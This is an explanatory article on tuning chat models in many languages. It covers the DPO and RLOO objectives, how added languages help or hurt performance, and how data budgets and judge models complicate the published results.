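# Balancing many languages in instruction and preference tuning

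## What does it mean to say that adding languages makes a model worse?

A chat assistant begins as a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then tune the model on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should answer. Much of the early work used almost entirely English examples. Multilingual tuning uses examples in several languages, in the hope that people who write in Turkish or Hindi will get answers as good as those English speakers get. Researchers often report gains from this, sometimes with losses in the same experiment. Whether the model got worse depends on what they measured and what they compared it with.

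### From raw text to an assistant

After pretraining, the stage of plain next-token prediction, a model given the prompt "How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt?" may well continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" Web pages often list questions one after another, so the model is doing what it was trained to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

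Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, closes much of that gap. Developers pair the prompt with a good answer, such as "Rinse it in cold water, then work in a little washing-up liquid", and train the model to give that answer a higher probability. The model then gives advice when asked about the shirt.

In preference tuning, which comes next, the model produces two answers to the coffee question, one that gives the steps and a long one that recommends a professional cleaner. An annotator, or another model, marks the first as better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers. They can also help a model learn good answers that its instruction-tuning examples never contained. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of the gain over instruction tuning alone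 to the search for such answers.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning and 33,000 for preference judgements, most of them in English. Their annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuned models also sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although these were very rare in the tuning data.

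Developers can choose the languages separately at each stage. A language is "seen" if it appears in the tuning data under study and "unseen" if it does not. An unseen language may still have been common in the pretraining data. High-resource languages, such as French or Russian, have a lot of training text, while low-resource languages, such as Swahili or Telugu, have little.

### The DPO loss, in one language and in several

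Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a common way to do preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

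$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $D$ is the fixed set of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training started. The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference.

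At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on the coffee pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, about 0.69, and the loss drops to about 0.41. Pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order carry the most weight in each update.

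The DPO loss is derived from the older reinforcement learning set-up, in which training maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the subtraction, leaving the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model during training.

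For several languages, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, write the objective as a plain average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; D_\ell)$$

$L$ is the set of languages, $|L|$ is their number, and $D_\ell$ is the preference data in language $\ell$. All terms share the same parameters $\theta$. With ten languages, each has a weight of one tenth, however many examples it has. Training can lower the average while the loss for one language rises. If the loss falls by 0.05 in nine languages and rises by 0.20 in the tenth, the average falls by 0.025, so the objective improves even though the model gets worse for speakers of the tenth language.

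### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs collected before training starts, often written by other models. In online methods, the model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Developers train the reward model on preference pairs to approximate human judgement. Its loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, so it learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ higher than the rejected answer $y_l$.

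REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, is the online method that matters most here. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it into preference tuning as a cheaper alternative to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues had used. For each prompt the model writes $k$ answers, and training follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

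$R_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $y_i$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference, $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the mean of $R$ over the other $k-1$ answers, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes $y_i$ more likely. The bracket compares each answer with the average of the others, which is why the method is called "leave one out". If two answers have $R$ values of 3 and 1, the better one gets a weight of +2 and the other −2. If both values are 3, both weights are 0 and these answers don't change the parameters.

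The choice between DPO and RLOO changes what training needs in each language. DPO on the Turkish version of the coffee question is limited by the quality of the Turkish preference pairs it trains on. RLOO needs only Turkish prompts, but its reward model has to tell good Turkish answers from bad ones thousands of times. Li and colleagues use a method between the two. In each round, their model writes four answers per prompt and scores them itself, and DPO then trains it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

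### Transfer, interference and the budget

Training in one language can improve results in another, which is called positive transfer, or worsen them, which is called negative interference. To test for interference, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, pretrained small networks on Wikipedia text in either a single language or that language plus English, then fine-tuned and tested both in the non-English language. On finding names in text, the Telugu score fell from 82.1 out of 100 to 76.2 when English was added, while the Swahili score rose from 85.1 to 86.1. Researchers had expected low-resource languages such as these to benefit. The experiment concerns pretraining, but the same comparison applies to tuning.

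In some later work, the term "interference" also implies a cause. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) traces interference to conflicting gradients, where an update that helps one language changes the shared parameters in a way that hurts another. This explanation may be right, but it needs its own evidence, because a drop can also come from less data per language, poorer data (including translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text), or limited model capacity. Limited capacity is the usual explanation for the "curse of multilinguality", the finding that at a fixed model size, covering more languages eventually lowers quality per language.

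The amount of data is a particularly likely confounder. A fixed-budget design holds the total number of examples constant, so each added language displaces examples in the others. Splitting a budget of 50,000 English examples evenly across 23 languages leaves roughly 2,200 in each, and English performance can fall only because the model saw 96% less English. An added-data design keeps the existing examples and adds new ones for each new language.

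### Four claims behind one word

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of good answers from a model before tuning, after tuning on English only, after tuning on three languages together, and after tuning on the row's language alone. The example uses an added-data design, so adding one language doesn't reduce the number of examples in any other.

| | Before tuning | English only | All three together | That language alone |
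|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55 | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Spanish | 42 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Turkish | 29 | 36 | 48 | 52 |
| Average of the three | 42 | 52 | 58 | 60 |
| Mathematics test | 41 | 41 | 38 | – |

A company whose customers all write in English would call the three-language model worse than the English-only one, because its English score is 66 rather than 70. But the three-language model has a better average across languages, at 58 against 52. Its Turkish score is 12 points higher than the English-only model's but 4 points lower than a Turkish-only model's, which is negative interference on the test that Wang and colleagues used. Spanish shows positive transfer, with a score of 60 against 58 for a Spanish-only model. The model's mathematics score fell by 3 points, although it answers everyday questions far better than it did before tuning.

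When tuning makes a model a better assistant but worse at a general skill such as mathematics, the loss is called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues saw it on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, and reduced it by mixing some pretraining updates into the preference stage. English-only tuning can also cause this loss, so a drop in a general skill counts against adding languages only if it is larger than the drop without them.

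Published results disagree in the same way. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) preference-tuned Aya 23 8B, an open model already instruction-tuned in 23 languages, and used a judge model to compare its answers with those of the untuned version. After DPO on 50,000 English examples, the tuned model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18.5 percentage points in English and by 2.7 on average across all 23 languages. With 50,000 examples spread across all 23 languages instead, the English margin fell to 8.0 and the average rose to 9.9. The experiment can therefore be accurately reported as showing that adding languages hurts or helps, depending on whether the measure is English or the average.

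The average also hides losses in individual languages. In a larger DPO run, with 10,000 examples in each of the 23 languages, the average margin over the untuned model was 11.2, but the margin for Spanish was −10.5. This alone does not show that the other languages interfered with Spanish, because DPO on Spanish data only might have done just as badly against the untuned model.

Dang and colleagues also looked for an alignment tax and found little. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the untuned model scored 48.2, the DPO model 48.5 and the RLOO model 48.0. On grade-school mathematics in seven languages, the average score fell from 36.6 to 36.1 with DPO and to 35.1 with RLOO. But the RLOO model's Spanish mathematics score fell from 45.2 to 38.4, so this kind of loss, too, can be concentrated in one language and barely change the average.

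Comparison with a single-language model is the most direct of these tests for interference, but it requires the most training because each language needs a separate run. Li and colleagues trained such baselines for ten languages on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 prompts for each single-language model and 100 per language for the joint model. If the joint model does worse in German, the cause could therefore be interference from the other languages or having only a tenth as many German prompts.

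### Judges, ties and translated prompts

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so most of this research relies on comparisons. Dang and colleagues used machine translations of 200 English prompts chosen to avoid references to particular cultures or places. Professionals corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish translations. The researchers then gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, two answers in random order and instructed it to favour an answer that is in the right language, follows the prompt, makes sense and reads fluently, or to declare a tie if neither is better.

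The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. When the judge can declare ties, the break-even win rate falls below 50%. In the 23-language DPO run on 50,000 examples, the tuned model won 47.0% of comparisons, lost 37.1% and tied 15.9%. Break-even was therefore about 42%, half of the comparisons that had a winner, so the model improved even though it won less than half of all comparisons.

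Win rate minus loss rate is therefore a safer measure than win rate alone, since one can rise while the other falls. When Dang and colleagues moved DPO from English only to five languages, again with 50,000 examples in total, the English win rate fell from 52.0% to 50.5%. The loss rate fell further, from 33.5% to 28.5%, so the margin grew from 18.5 to 22.0 points. Judged by win rate alone, the four extra languages would seem to have hurt English.

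Small test sets make all of these comparisons less certain. If we treat the 200 prompts as independent, the margin for a single language has a 95% uncertainty of roughly 13 points either way. The Spanish result of −10.5 and the 10.5-point drop in English both fall within that range. Averages over 23 languages are much more precise, but less so than 4,600 independent comparisons would be, because every language uses the same 200 prompts.

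*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) found that translated versions of standard benchmarks can be a reliable proxy for human preference in various languages. However, their quality depended on the translation service, and some answer options were blank or still in English.

The judge is the less reliable part of the measurement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the method, traces it to 2023 work in which GPT-4 matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time in English. The same work found that judge models can favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because they wrote it. Length could matter here because tuning produced longer answers. In a summarisation test by Dang and colleagues, the untuned model averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO model 171 and the best DPO model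 234. They used different models for the reward and the final judgement, and the two agreed on 87.3% of rankings across the 23 languages. But both models could share a weakness in a language such as Turkish, so their agreement doesn't establish that human judges would agree with them.

There is less evidence that model judges are reliable outside the large languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu had models score parallel data in 25 languages in 2025 and found a mean Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was even lower for low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual pretraining improved it. The survey adds that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. A reported five-point gain or loss in Swahili therefore deserves more doubt than the same change in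 English.

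## Do the extra languages do the harm, or the data they displace?

When a model's English answers get worse after tuning on 23 languages, the cause may be interference from the other 22 or the loss of the English examples they displaced. An experiment with a fixed data budget changes both at once, but one that adds the other languages while keeping all the English examples can tell them apart.

Let $B$ be the number of examples in an English-only run and $L$ the number of languages in the mix. Under a fixed budget with an even split, English keeps $B/L$ examples and loses a fraction $1 - 1/L$ of its data. With added data, each language has $B$ examples and the total grows to $BL$. For $B = 50{,}000$:

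| Languages | English share of the mix | English examples, fixed budget | English data lost, fixed budget | Total examples, added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50,000 | 0% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 25,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 10,000 | 80% | 250,000 |
| 23 | 4.3% | about 2,170 | 96% | 1,150,000 |

English makes up the same share of the mix in both designs, so with 23 languages, a batch of 64 examples contains about three English ones. The designs differ in how much English the model sees over the whole run and in how long it trains. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, the added-data design takes 23 times as many updates as training on English alone, while the fixed-budget design takes no more.

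Write $S$ for the English score, $E_n$ for a model tuned on $n$ English examples and nothing else, and $M$ for the 23-language model on a fixed budget. The loss in English then splits into two parts:

$$S(E_{50{,}000}) - S(M) = \underbrace{\big[S(E_{50{,}000}) - S(E_{2{,}170})\big]}_{\text{displaced English data}} + \underbrace{\big[S(E_{2{,}170}) - S(M)\big]}_{\text{effect of the other languages}}$$

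A fall in English scores under a fixed budget can't by itself show interference from the other languages, because the model also trains on less English data. Separating the two effects takes a third run, on the reduced English data alone. Suppose the English-only model scores 70 and the 23-language model 66 (invented figures). If training on 2,170 English examples alone gives a score of 63, losing English data lowered the score by 7 points and adding the other languages raised it by 3. If it gives 69, losing English data lowered the score by only 1 point and adding the other languages lowered it by 3 more. The published result would be a fall from 70 to 66 in both cases.

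Comparing the tuned model only with its untuned version is even less informative. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), multilingual instruction tuning of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, lowered correctness on English problems by 8.8%. English-only tuning lowered it by 9.2%, so the extra languages don't appear to explain the drop.

### Small doses of other languages

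The early instruction-tuning experiments mostly tested how little multilingual data was enough. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) mainly used Meta's Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. Every run used 3,200 conversations and 2,000 updates. Each new language replaced 200 English conversations with 200 of its own, up to a mix of English, Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. That mix still had 2,200 English conversations, so English lost at most 31% of its data.

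English helpfulness, as graded by GPT-3.5, stayed flat throughout. Scores in high- and medium-resource languages jumped when the 200 Spanish conversations were added, and levelled off once the training mix had three languages. Whether the mix included the tested language made little difference. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic remained mostly nonsense, probably because Llama 2's pretraining data contained so little of these languages.

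Much of the jump came from the model learning to reply in the user's language. After English-only tuning, Llama 2 often replied to a German question in English, and Kew and colleagues gave any reply in the wrong language the lowest grade. Two hundred Spanish conversations can teach a model to match the language of the question, even though they can't teach it much German. On multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter or a label, the extra languages brought no consistent gain.

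Kew and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of languages separately from that of the number of non-English examples. With 400 non-English conversations in every run, helpfulness rose as they spread the conversations over more languages. Adding more conversations in the same languages helped less. Total data and training steps were the same in all runs, so neither can explain why more languages helped. However, they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and a handful of languages, and the main benefit may again be replying in the right language.

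Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) removed much more of the English data in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model of unpublished size pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 examples in up to 12 languages. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on all 4,640 examples in the test language. A score of 50 meant that the two models did equally well.

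Replacing 40 English examples with examples from the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, clearly improved the average score in those languages. In a second experiment with six tuning languages, a similarly small number of multilingual examples also helped six languages that were not in the tuning data. As the multilingual share grew, performance in English got worse. When all 12 languages had equal shares, about 387 English examples remained, 92% fewer than in the full English set. The comparison was with a model tuned on that full set, not with one tuned on 387 English examples, so the decline may be due entirely to the missing English data.

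The same evenly split model roughly matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of the 12 languages, though each of those models had 12 times as much data in its language. Either the other languages made up for the missing data, or 387 examples were already nearly enough. The results for languages left out of tuning favour the first explanation, transfer between languages. When Shaham and colleagues split the budget among more languages, the average score in six unseen languages rose to almost 50 at around four languages and then flattened. The models had no tuning examples in those six languages, yet came close to models tuned on 4,640 examples in the language being tested.

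A more recent result also suggests that a modest substitution does English little harm. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), replacing 2,000 of 24,000 training items with Tamil ones raised Tamil accuracy by 7.9 points on the tasks those items covered, while English stayed stable. A developer can evidently damage one language without adding any others. In the same paper, adding retrieval examples only in English cut Tamil retrieval accuracy from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English retrieval accuracy moved by less than 3 points.

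### Keeping the original examples

An added-data design keeps all the English examples, so a drop in English performance can't come from having fewer of them. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) machine-translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions with answers written by a language model, into eight more languages. They compared a separate model for each language, one model tuned on all nine sets (about 468,000 examples), and one tuned on a 52,000-example sample of the nine (roughly 5,800 per language).

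The outcome depended on the training method. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, the joint model usually matched or beat the single-language models. Across five models of around 7 billion parameters and six test languages, the single-language model did better in only 2 of 30 cases. When Chen and colleagues updated every parameter of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, single-language tuning was generally better below 1.7 billion parameters and at 7 billion.

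That second result is evidence of negative interference, because each language had its full 52,000 examples in both models. The evidence is not very strong, since Chen and colleagues used 50 test prompts per language, which GPT-3.5 graded from 1 to 3, and the advantage did not change steadily with model size. Across systems, though, GPT-3.5's scores correlated closely with human scores in the four languages they checked.

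Comparing the two joint models also shows the effect of reducing the data per language while keeping all nine languages. The full mix was only slightly better than the sample on languages in the tuning data, and the sample did better on Bengali and Norwegian, which were in neither mix. Cutting every language by 89% therefore did little damage here, presumably because 5,800 examples were still enough to learn the format of an answer. Losing 96% of 50,000 English examples may be just as harmless for some skills but harmful for others that need more practice.

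Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) tested both designs in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*. They used English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, with either 1,030 or about 64,000 examples per language. The full mixes contained all five versions of every example. The sampled mixes contained each example once, in one of the five languages, so they were the same size as a single-language set.

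With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full mixes improved the average score across languages over single-language tuning. The sampled mixes showed no clear pattern. The model tuned on a five-language sample of 1,030 examples (206 per language) beat the single-language models on average, but the one tuned on 64,000 examples (about 12,800 per language) did worse than they did. This doesn't fit the simple idea that displacement hurts most when data is scarce. Weber and colleagues suggest that the cause may be noise in the larger set, whose answers came from ChatGPT. With the larger Mixtral-8x7B, both full and sampled mixes usually helped, but the team did not tune it on the 64,000-example sets.

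They report gains of up to 9.9%, or 0.99 points on a ten-point scale. That is the largest of many differences, and it compares a five-language model with an Italian-only model that had a fifth as much data. GPT-4 scored most of the models only once, so they could not estimate how much the scores would vary between runs. Human judges preferred the five-language model's German answers to a German-only model's in 62.8% of 242 cases. But in French, the French-only model scored higher than the five-language one.

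For *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, Ji and Chen (2024) tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM 52 times, adding one language at a time. Each language contributed its own version of the same set of about 65,000 instructions. Average accuracy rose with the number of languages on two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning and fluctuated on a third. Accuracy in a language usually improved once its own examples were added. Languages without examples in the training data gained little as others were added, a less encouraging result than Shaham and colleagues found for open-ended answers.

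The best number of languages varied with the test. On story completion, English accuracy peaked at 27 languages. On pronoun resolution, English and Chinese both did best after tuning on English alone. Accuracy on all three tests dropped sharply when Korean was added, although the training loss looked normal. Ji and Chen trained only once on each mix and added the languages in only one order, so the drop could be due to a single bad run rather than to Korean. Excluding the first model that included Korean raises the correlation between the number of languages and English accuracy on story completion from 0.15 to 0.41.

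The length of training changed along with the languages. Ji and Chen give the number of updates as

$$U = \left\lceil \frac{N \times L \times E}{B \times W} \right\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per language, $L$ the number of languages, $E$ the number of passes through the data, $B$ now the batch size on each processor, and $W$ the number of processors. They added processors as the data grew, which raised the overall batch size from 256 to 1,280. With three passes, that still means going from roughly 760 updates for one language to about 7,900 for 52. The 52-language model had seen more languages, but it had also trained for ten times as many updates, on batches five times as large.

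### 220 runs with equal data in every language

The most systematic test of added data is *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, April 2026), which combined 22 language mixes, two tasks and five models in 220 instruction-tuning runs. The models were Qwen-3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3 at 1 and 4 billion, none of them previously instruction-tuned. The mixes ranged from English alone to ten languages, and every language in a mix contributed the same number of parallel examples.

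One task was mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions per language for training and 250 grade-school problems for testing. The other was API calling, in which the model must turn a user's request into a correctly formatted command for an outside tool, such as a calculator. The API data came from an English dataset translated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 3,000 training examples and 399 test examples per language. An API call counted as correct only if the tool's name and every argument matched exactly. Both tasks test narrow skills, so the results are limited evidence about an assistant's tone or general helpfulness, but both have right answers and can be scored without a model as a judge.

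Dhaliwal and colleagues tested English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, plus Telugu, which was never in the training data. Adding one language to English had these effects compared with English-only tuning:

| Language tested | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, mathematics | Comparisons in which the two-language model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 points | 8.4 points | 87.5% |
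| Another non-English language | 3.38 points | 1.6 points | 74.4% |
| English | 0.88 points | 3.4 points | 75.0% |

The gain in the added language is expected. The gain in English is better evidence on whether extra languages do harm, but it is small. On tests of this size, 3.4 points is eight or nine mathematics problems, and 0.88 points is three or four API calls. The 75% win rate is 30 wins in 40 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 59.8% to 85.8%. That interval is probably too narrow, because each English-only model served as the baseline for four two-language models, so one baseline that was weak by chance could produce four wins.

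As the mixes grew to ten languages, accuracy generally rose or held steady. Bengali and Swahili, the low-resource languages, gained most. The high-resource languages levelled off, and with one exception they did not clearly decline.

That exception was the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on API calling. Its accuracy rose up to four training languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group, then slipped as more were added. Dhaliwal and colleagues interpret this as interference in a model with too little capacity, which is possible but needs evidence from more than one model. Displacement can't explain the decline, since no language lost any examples. The choice of checkpoint might explain some of it. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best average validation accuracy over all languages in the mix. As the mix grows, that checkpoint may be further from the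 best one for any single language. The same model showed no such decline in mathematics.

They then tested whether training on more languages could replace training on the test language itself. They compared a model tuned on the test language and one other with models tuned on four, six or nine languages that did not include it. In Spanish and Japanese, the six- and nine-language models were never significantly worse. Training on the test language mattered more for Bengali and Swahili, where even the nine-language model matched the two-language model in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it.

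Models also did as well in English without English training data once the mix had six or more languages. But the translated API-calling data kept tool and parameter names in English, so these models still trained on part of that task in English. The 62.5% figure is also only five of eight cases, from two large models, two tasks and two languages. And the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that two models are equal, because on 250 problems a real gap of 8 points can easily fall short of significance.

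Finally, Dhaliwal and colleagues pooled their results in a regression that predicts accuracy from the model's size and family, the task, whether the model had any tuning, whether the test language was in the mix, and the number of training languages $L$. They entered $L$ as $\sqrt{L/10}$ to allow for diminishing returns. Including the test language in the mix added 8.9 points of accuracy. The coefficient for the number of languages was 0.053, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.089. Going from one language to ten therefore adds $0.053 \times (1 - \sqrt{0.1})$, or about 3.6 points, on top of any benefit from including the test language. Going from one to two adds only 0.7 points.

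The square root of $L$ always increases with $L$, so this regression could not have detected a peak followed by a decline. It supports an average benefit up to ten languages, but it is not evidence that the benefit continues for every model.

### More languages or more training?

Dhaliwal and colleagues used translations so that adding languages would not add new problems. A model tuned on ten languages trains on the same 10,000 mathematics problems as one tuned only on English, so it does not benefit from wider content. But it still trains on 100,000 examples, with each problem worded in ten different ways.

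A model trained on more languages also gets many more updates. Dhaliwal and colleagues processed 512 examples per update and made at most six passes through the data. For API calling, that comes to about 35 updates with English only, about 70 with two languages and about 350 with ten. They chose six passes as enough for every run to converge, and picked the best checkpoint from each. But 35 updates is very few, so some of the apparent benefit of Spanish or Swahili could come from longer training.

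The regression can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. Within each task, every language adds the same number of examples, so total data is exactly proportional to $L$, and the coefficient of 0.053 could reflect either. The results for left-out languages have the same problem. In mathematics, a nine-language model had 90,000 training examples, while the two-language model it was compared with had 20,000.

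A fairer baseline would give the English-only model the same number of updates. A second baseline would replace the second-language examples with English paraphrases of the same problems. If two-language tuning still did better, the gain could be attributed to the second language itself. Dhaliwal and colleagues list comparisons at a fixed token budget as future work. Until someone runs them, the best evidence that variety helps by itself is a small experiment by Kew and colleagues with 400 non-English conversations.

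Extra training weakens the evidence for gains more than the evidence for harm. It could make an added language look helpful when it isn't, or mask mild interference so that scores appear to level off. But it should not normally make a model worse, especially when the researchers keep the best checkpoint. Qwen-3 0.6B declined despite the extra updates, which makes the decline harder to dismiss, although it was small and appeared in only one of ten combinations of model and task.

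*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) compares the two budgets on a much narrower task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance at 12 languages was down about 40% when data grew with the number of languages, and about 52% when the total number of training tokens was capped. The best number of languages for a typical language was 2.5 with growing data and 2.1 with the cap. Displaced data made the decline worse, but most of it remained when each language kept its data. The experiment does not identify what caused the rest, and a spelling task may benefit far less from other languages than a chat assistant does. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' runs, which also used growing data, nine of the ten combinations of model and task showed no clear decline with up to ten languages.

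## What happens when preference data is spread over many languages?

Developers can translate instruction-tuning examples from English, but judgements of which answer is better barely exist outside a few large languages. An early project, Okapi (2023), built preference data for 26 languages from translated instructions. ChatGPT ranked the answers after they were translated back into English, and the project tuned a separate model for each language. Multilingual models with no preference tuning later outperformed these models. Dang and colleagues investigated whether the cause was preference tuning in many languages or the data.

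Their 2024 experiment varied the number of languages, the amount of data and the training method on a single model, Aya 23 8B. The model's instruction tuning had covered all 23 languages in the experiment, so it could already generate text even in the "unseen" languages.

### Building answer pairs in 23 languages

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The team translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. Two models from the company Cohere then answered them. Command works mainly in English, so it answered the English prompts and the team machine-translated its answers into the other languages. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in each language. A Cohere reward model scored both answers, and the team treated the higher-scoring one as the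 preferred answer.

The Turkish version of a question about coffee stains would therefore come with one answer written in Turkish and one translated from English, while the English version would have two answers written in English.

DPO trained on these pairs. In the RLOO runs, Aya wrote two answers to each prompt and the same reward model scored them, so both methods pursued the same model's idea of a good answer. Every run updated all 8 billion parameters and was set to make two passes through one of four mixtures:

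- English only, with 50,000 prompts.
- English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, with 10,000 prompts each.
- All 23 languages at the same total of 50,000, which leaves about 2,200 prompts each.
- All 23 languages with 10,000 prompts each, or 230,000 in total.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each tuned model won and lost against the original Aya 23 8B, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo on 200 open-ended prompts per language. The margin is wins minus losses.

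| Method and mixture | English prompts | English: won | lost | margin | 23 languages: won | lost | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 50,000 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 18.5 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| DPO, 5 languages | 10,000 | 50.5 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 4.7 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | about 2,200 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 8.0 | 47.0 | 37.1 | 9.9 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 10,000 | 57.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 11.2 |
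| RLOO, English only | 50,000 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 38.9 | 7.5 |
| RLOO, 5 languages | 10,000 | 55.5 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | about 2,200 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 10,000 | 53.0 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 | 16.4 |

The average win rate of five-language RLOO is 54.4%. The paper's running text gives it as 54.0%, which is the figure for 23 languages.

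### Why English fell under DPO and then recovered

With DPO and a fixed budget, the English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% as the mixture grew from one language to 23. Dang and colleagues first took this as a sign that DPO is "more prone to negative interference" than RLOO, but softened the claim to "may be more prone" in the version published in November 2024.

The 7.5-point fall in the English win rate is suggestive at best. A win rate of 52% on 200 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48/200}$, about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fall is only 1.5 standard errors. The evidence for the recovery is stronger. When the 23-language mixture grew from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts, the English win rate rose by 13.0 points, or 2.6 standard errors, although the rise in the margin is closer to two. These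 calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which could be considerable, because the paper reports one result for each mixture.

English reached its highest score with the larger mixture, which contains all 22 other languages but restores the English data from about 2,200 prompts to 10,000. This suggests that English fell earlier because the other languages displaced English data, not because their presence was itself harmful. The control that would settle this, a DPO run on 2,200 English pairs alone, is missing.

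The five-language mixture and the largest one can also be compared to see what happened when 18 languages were added without reducing the data for the original five, since both mixtures contain 10,000 prompts in each of those five. Under DPO, the English margin rose from 22.0 in the smaller mixture to 26.5 in the larger. The average margin for the other four languages rose from about 4.4, calculated from the published averages for all 23 languages and for the 18 left out of training, to 11.6. Both gains are small enough to be noise, and the larger run trained on 4.6 times as many prompts, but neither result suggests that the extra languages harmed the original five.

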